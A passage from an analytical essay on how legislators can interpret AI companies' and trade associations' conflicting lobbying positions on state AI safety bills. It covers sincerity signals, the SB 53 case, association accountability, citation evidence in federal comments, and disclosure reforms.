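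Hall and Deardorff offer a rival theory in which lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research, political intelligence and drafting that the legislators' own staff don't have time for. The theory fits Illinois quite well, since Mary Edly-Allen already wanted a safety law before she backed the one negotiated with OpenAI and Anthropic. If Hall and Deardorff are right, a legislator may learn more from which bills a company's lobbyists spend their time on than from which ones it endorses.

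### Does the company mean it?

A company sincerely supports a bill, in the sense used here, if it would want the bill to pass even if nobody knew its position. Sincere support can be selfish, as when a company wants a safety law because the law would burden its competitors.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a legislator sees a 50 percent chance that a company sincerely supports a bill. She thinks that 80 percent of sincere supporters would endorse it, and that 30 percent of insincere ones would do so for the good publicity. She expects fewer to testify against their own association, with rates of 40 percent for sincere supporters and 5 percent for companies that secretly want the bill to fail.

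| What the company does | If sincere | If insincere | Chance that it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the bill | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| Testifies against its association | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| Doesn't testify against its association | 60% | 95% | 39% |

Testifying for a bill is stronger evidence of a company's sincerity than endorsing it, even though most sincere companies don't testify, because sincere companies are eight times as likely as insincere ones to testify but less than three times as likely to endorse. A legislator shouldn't count both as separate evidence about the same company, since one that testifies for a bill has also endorsed it.

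The result depends heavily on the assumption that 5 percent of insincere companies would testify. If 10 percent would, the chance that a testifying company is sincere falls from 89 to 80 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic's testimony in Illinois is probably closer to the 10 percent case, because TechNet had criticised only one requirement and they risked little by contradicting it. Leaving an association, as Curi reported that Anthropic did over chips, is harder to do for show.

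Endorsements also become less informative as a policy becomes more popular. CSIS describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, with bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. Once such a rule is common, an insincere company has little reason to oppose it. If 70 percent of insincere companies would endorse a framework law, an endorsement raises the chance that a company is sincere only from 50 to 53 percent. Legislators could therefore learn more from OpenAI and Anthropic's support for the Illinois audits than they could have from the companies' support for another framework law without audits.

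### How to read conflicting positions

When a company and an association disagree about a bill, a legislator or her staff can work through five steps:

1. Write down which version of the bill each organisation was responding to, and set aside statements about older ones.
2. Check whether the company belonged to the association on that date, and which other members the bill would cover.
3. Sort the objections into those about the bill's aim and those about its text, because an amendment can usually fix only the text.
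4. Look for acts that would have been expensive for an insincere company.
5. Compare the public position with what the organisation's lobbyists have asked for in private.

California's SB 53 is a good test because the positions on it were so mixed. An Assembly member could have used the steps shortly before the final vote in September 2025.

Anthropic's endorsement and the letter from TechNet, CCIA and CalChamber both responded to the 5 September text, so a legislator can compare them. Chamber of Progress probably wrote about an earlier draft, so she should ask it for an updated letter before giving its position any weight.

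Of the three associations, only TechNet is known to have had Anthropic as a member. Anthropic's disagreement with the other two shows mainly that they represent other companies.

The associations' remaining requests, such as more time to correct violations, were all objections to the text. Anthropic wrote in its endorsement that frontier safety is "best addressed at the federal level", as the Future of Life Institute noted in the winter 2025 edition of its index of AI companies. Anthropic therefore shared some of the associations' doubts about state laws.

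Neither Anthropic nor TechNet had given up or risked much by taking its position. Anthropic had endorsed practices that it mostly followed already, and its disagreement with TechNet was mild. Its endorsement was probably sincere, but the endorsement itself adds little evidence of that.

As a last step, the legislator would need to call the bill's sponsor, who might tell her which organisations had asked for the third-party audits to be removed. If Anthropic had asked, its endorsement would still be sincere, but she could infer less from it about whether Anthropic would accept a stricter bill.

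The legislator could conclude that at least one large developer found the bill manageable, which is useful evidence against claims that nobody could comply. She would learn almost nothing from TechNet's registered position about whether the bill was workable, but the association's specific requests would be worth considering on their merits. She would still know very little about what Google, Meta or OpenAI wanted. OpenAI didn't name the bill in its letter to Governor Newsom, so she could reasonably ask the company for a direct answer.

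A legislator may read a firm's public position quite differently after seeing its private requests. Hashim writes that Anthropic has presented itself as a company that pushes for tough regulation even when this harms its own interests. The leak of its draft federal bill left safety advocates "viscerally angry", according to Stanciuc. Anthony Cimino, quoted by Mowshowitz, says the company's lobbyists had shared the draft with only a small number of congressional offices. Only those offices could compare it with Anthropic's public statements before the leak.

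### Should members answer for their associations?

Some outside groups count an association's position against its members. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, including how they engage with proposed safety laws. The evidence for that indicator includes public statements, testimony and "participation in regulatory coalitions".

Seven outside reviewers use the evidence to grade companies in six areas, and the index averages their grades. The reviewers can weight the indicators in each area as they like. If they weighted them equally, policy engagement, one of ten indicators in its area, would make up about 1/60 of a company's overall grade. An association's letter can therefore do little to change that grade, but a legislator or journalist might also read the evidence itself.

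The Future of Life Institute has described similar companies' positions differently. In 2025 it recorded Meta as opposing New York's RAISE Act through its affiliated groups, including Tech:NYC and CCIA. For Google, it used the same two groups' letters but wrote only that industry groups "with ties to" the company had opposed the Act.

Its winter 2025 edition similarly listed TechNet's opposition to SB 53 in Google's entry but not in Anthropic's or OpenAI's, although TechNet had announced both as members. If the Institute had applied the same rule to all three companies, it would have recorded Anthropic as both endorsing and opposing the bill.

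There is still a good case for holding members partly responsible for their association's position. They pay for the lobbying, and large AI developers have their own press offices, so they can easily say publicly when they disagree. Attributing the association's position to its members gives them a reason to do so.

An association's position can support a reasonable guess about what a member company wants. Meta helped found two of the three groups that the Institute named in its entry on the RAISE Act. If Meta had liked the bill, it would probably have said so or asked at least one of those two groups to stay out of the debate.

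A company isn't necessarily to blame for a position its association takes, since members can't check every position and the company may have argued against that one and lost. Blaming companies for membership alone would also push those that disagree to quit, leaving fewer members to argue for safety laws from inside the associations.

The best rule for a legislator is probably to presume that an association's position is likely to be a member company's own if the bill would cover the company, the company has a seat on the association's board or a similar body, and it has had reasonable time to object but hasn't. This presumption should no longer apply if the company publicly disagrees with the position.

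Under this rule, Meta would bear some responsibility for Tech:NYC's request for a veto if its executive was already on the group's board in 2025. Anthropic would bear none for TechNet's position on SB 53. It would remain unclear whether OpenAI bears any, because it said nothing on SB 53 but isn't known to have a seat on TechNet's council.

Even when the presumption applies, "the association opposed the bill and its member was silent" would be more accurate than "the member opposed the bill." Readers can then draw their own conclusion and revise it if the member later takes a position.

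The 2026 index gives more attention to what companies do themselves. It criticises the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI for reassuring public messages that don't match their commercial conduct and legislative positions. Its evidence stops on 3 June 2026, before the dispute over the Massachusetts evaluations and the leak of Anthropic's draft bill. One of the seven reviewers founded Encode, which supports the Massachusetts bill. A legislator should therefore read the index as she would read advice from anyone with known views.

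### Who supplies more evidence?

A legislator can also look at how well companies and associations support their arguments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) compares the evidence that different groups gave to US federal agencies. Excluding duplicates and comments under two pages, it covers 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposed rules and requests for information from ten agencies. Businesses submitted 709 of those comments.

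Tran and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the citations from each comment, then sorted them into research articles, legal sources, government sources and websites. They compared the comments using regressions that controlled for comment length, the organisation commenting and the proposal it was commenting on.

Trade associations and coalitions cited about 67 percent more sources in their comments than businesses did. A business comment of typical length had about four citations, which implies nearly seven for an association comment of the same length. Civil society groups and universities cited even more, at 2.3 and 2.4 times the business rate, although the differences between them and the associations could be due to chance.

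| Type of source | Associations' citations compared with businesses' |
|---|---|
| Legal sources | 3.3 times |
| Government sources | 2.3 times |
| Websites | 1.7 times |
| Research articles | 1.1 times (could be chance) |

Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which companies rely on informal sources while their associations make the legal and governmental case. This is plausible, since an association's staff write about regulation all the time and can reuse their legal research. This division would also help a legislator, because she can check a legal citation much more easily than a company's claim about its own costs.

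Companies also cited their own research more often. About 16 percent of the research articles they cited had an author from the same company, compared with under 2 percent for associations. Nearly two-thirds of the companies' self-citations were to preprints, which had not been peer reviewed when cited. When a company cited itself, the agency was relying on it for both the argument and the evidence. That doesn't make the research wrong, and a developer may be the only organisation able to study its own models.

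The number of citations is a crude measure of quality. Tran and colleagues didn't examine whether each source supported the claim next to it, so a letter with ten irrelevant court cases would look better than one with a single decisive test result. They also couldn't count a company's unpublished knowledge, such as how many engineers it needs to prepare for an audit. Such knowledge may be the most useful thing a developer can tell a legislator, though it is also the easiest to exaggerate.

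The study doesn't compare each company with its own association, and it covers federal agencies rather than state legislatures. The proposals dealt with AI in general, so the results may not hold for frontier safety bills. Businesses cited less than every other kind of organisation, which counts against the idea that companies dominate this process by giving regulators large amounts of technical evidence.

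### Would disclosure help?

The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act requires organisations that lobby Congress above a certain level to file quarterly reports on their lobbyists, spending and issues. The reports needn't include the organisation's position or the clause at issue, and they don't cover lobbying of state legislatures, which have their own rules.

The Act's rule on naming members is of limited use in finding out who directs an association's lobbying. An association must name any organisation that gives more than $5,000 towards its lobbying in a quarter and actively takes part in planning, supervising or controlling that lobbying. The National Association of Manufacturers challenged this rule in court and lost its appeal in 2009. But an association generally doesn't have to name such a member in its report if its website already lists the member, and a reader of the website can't tell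 which of the listed members helped plan the lobbying.

Companies could publish the missing information in lobbying alignment reports, which compare a company's positions with those of its associations. Oil and mining companies began publishing these reports under pressure from investors concerned about climate change. In 2019, Shell reviewed 19 associations, found some misalignment with nine of them, and said it would leave a tenth, the American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers.

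An AI developer could publish a report listing each safety bill, the version, the association's position and the company's own, and whether the company had asked the association to change its position. But the company would be assessing itself and could describe a serious conflict as "partial alignment". An annual report would also come too late for a bill like the one in Illinois. It would be more useful for spotting patterns, such as a company that disagreed with TechNet five times in a year and never raised it. Investor pressure may work less well in AI, because the founders of Google and Meta control most of the shareholder votes at their companies.

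A committee can get some of the same information faster by asking. When an association's lobbyist testifies, the chair could ask which members the bill would cover, which of them asked the association to oppose it, and whether any disagreed. The lobbyist might refuse to answer, but the refusal would be public. If TechNet had told the Illinois Senate that Google objected to the audits and that OpenAI and Anthropic didn't, legislators would have learned much more than from its statement of concern.

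Requiring such answers would be harder. American courts protect the privacy of membership in some circumstances, so a broad requirement could face a constitutional challenge. Associations might also consult their members less, so that they could truthfully say nobody had disagreed. A voluntary question avoids both problems and takes only a minute, so it would probably be worth asking even if the answer were evasive.

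A bill's sponsor could publish the amendments that outside groups propose, which would let anyone compare a company's private requests with its public position. Companies would probably make some requests by phone instead, so this would work best for detailed legal wording, which is hard to dictate. Anthropic's draft federal bill, for example, would have been easy to publish.

Funding disclosure would help most with groups whose members are unclear, such as the American Innovators Network. Super PACs show that frequent disclosure of donors is practical. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports, based on October's filings, that Leading the Future received no new donations in the previous quarter. The public therefore learned within weeks that donors had apparently lost enthusiasm.

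Even those filings have gaps. A related super PAC, Building the Future, also reported no donations up to 30 September, but it had spent $400,000 on a South Carolina race by mid-October. Hashim and Irwin infer that it raised money after the cut-off date. Such a delay could matter more to a legislator than the disclosure itself, since Illinois passed its audit law in less time than the interval between a super PAC's quarterly filings. If a group had to name its largest funders when it testified, she would know who they were before she voted.
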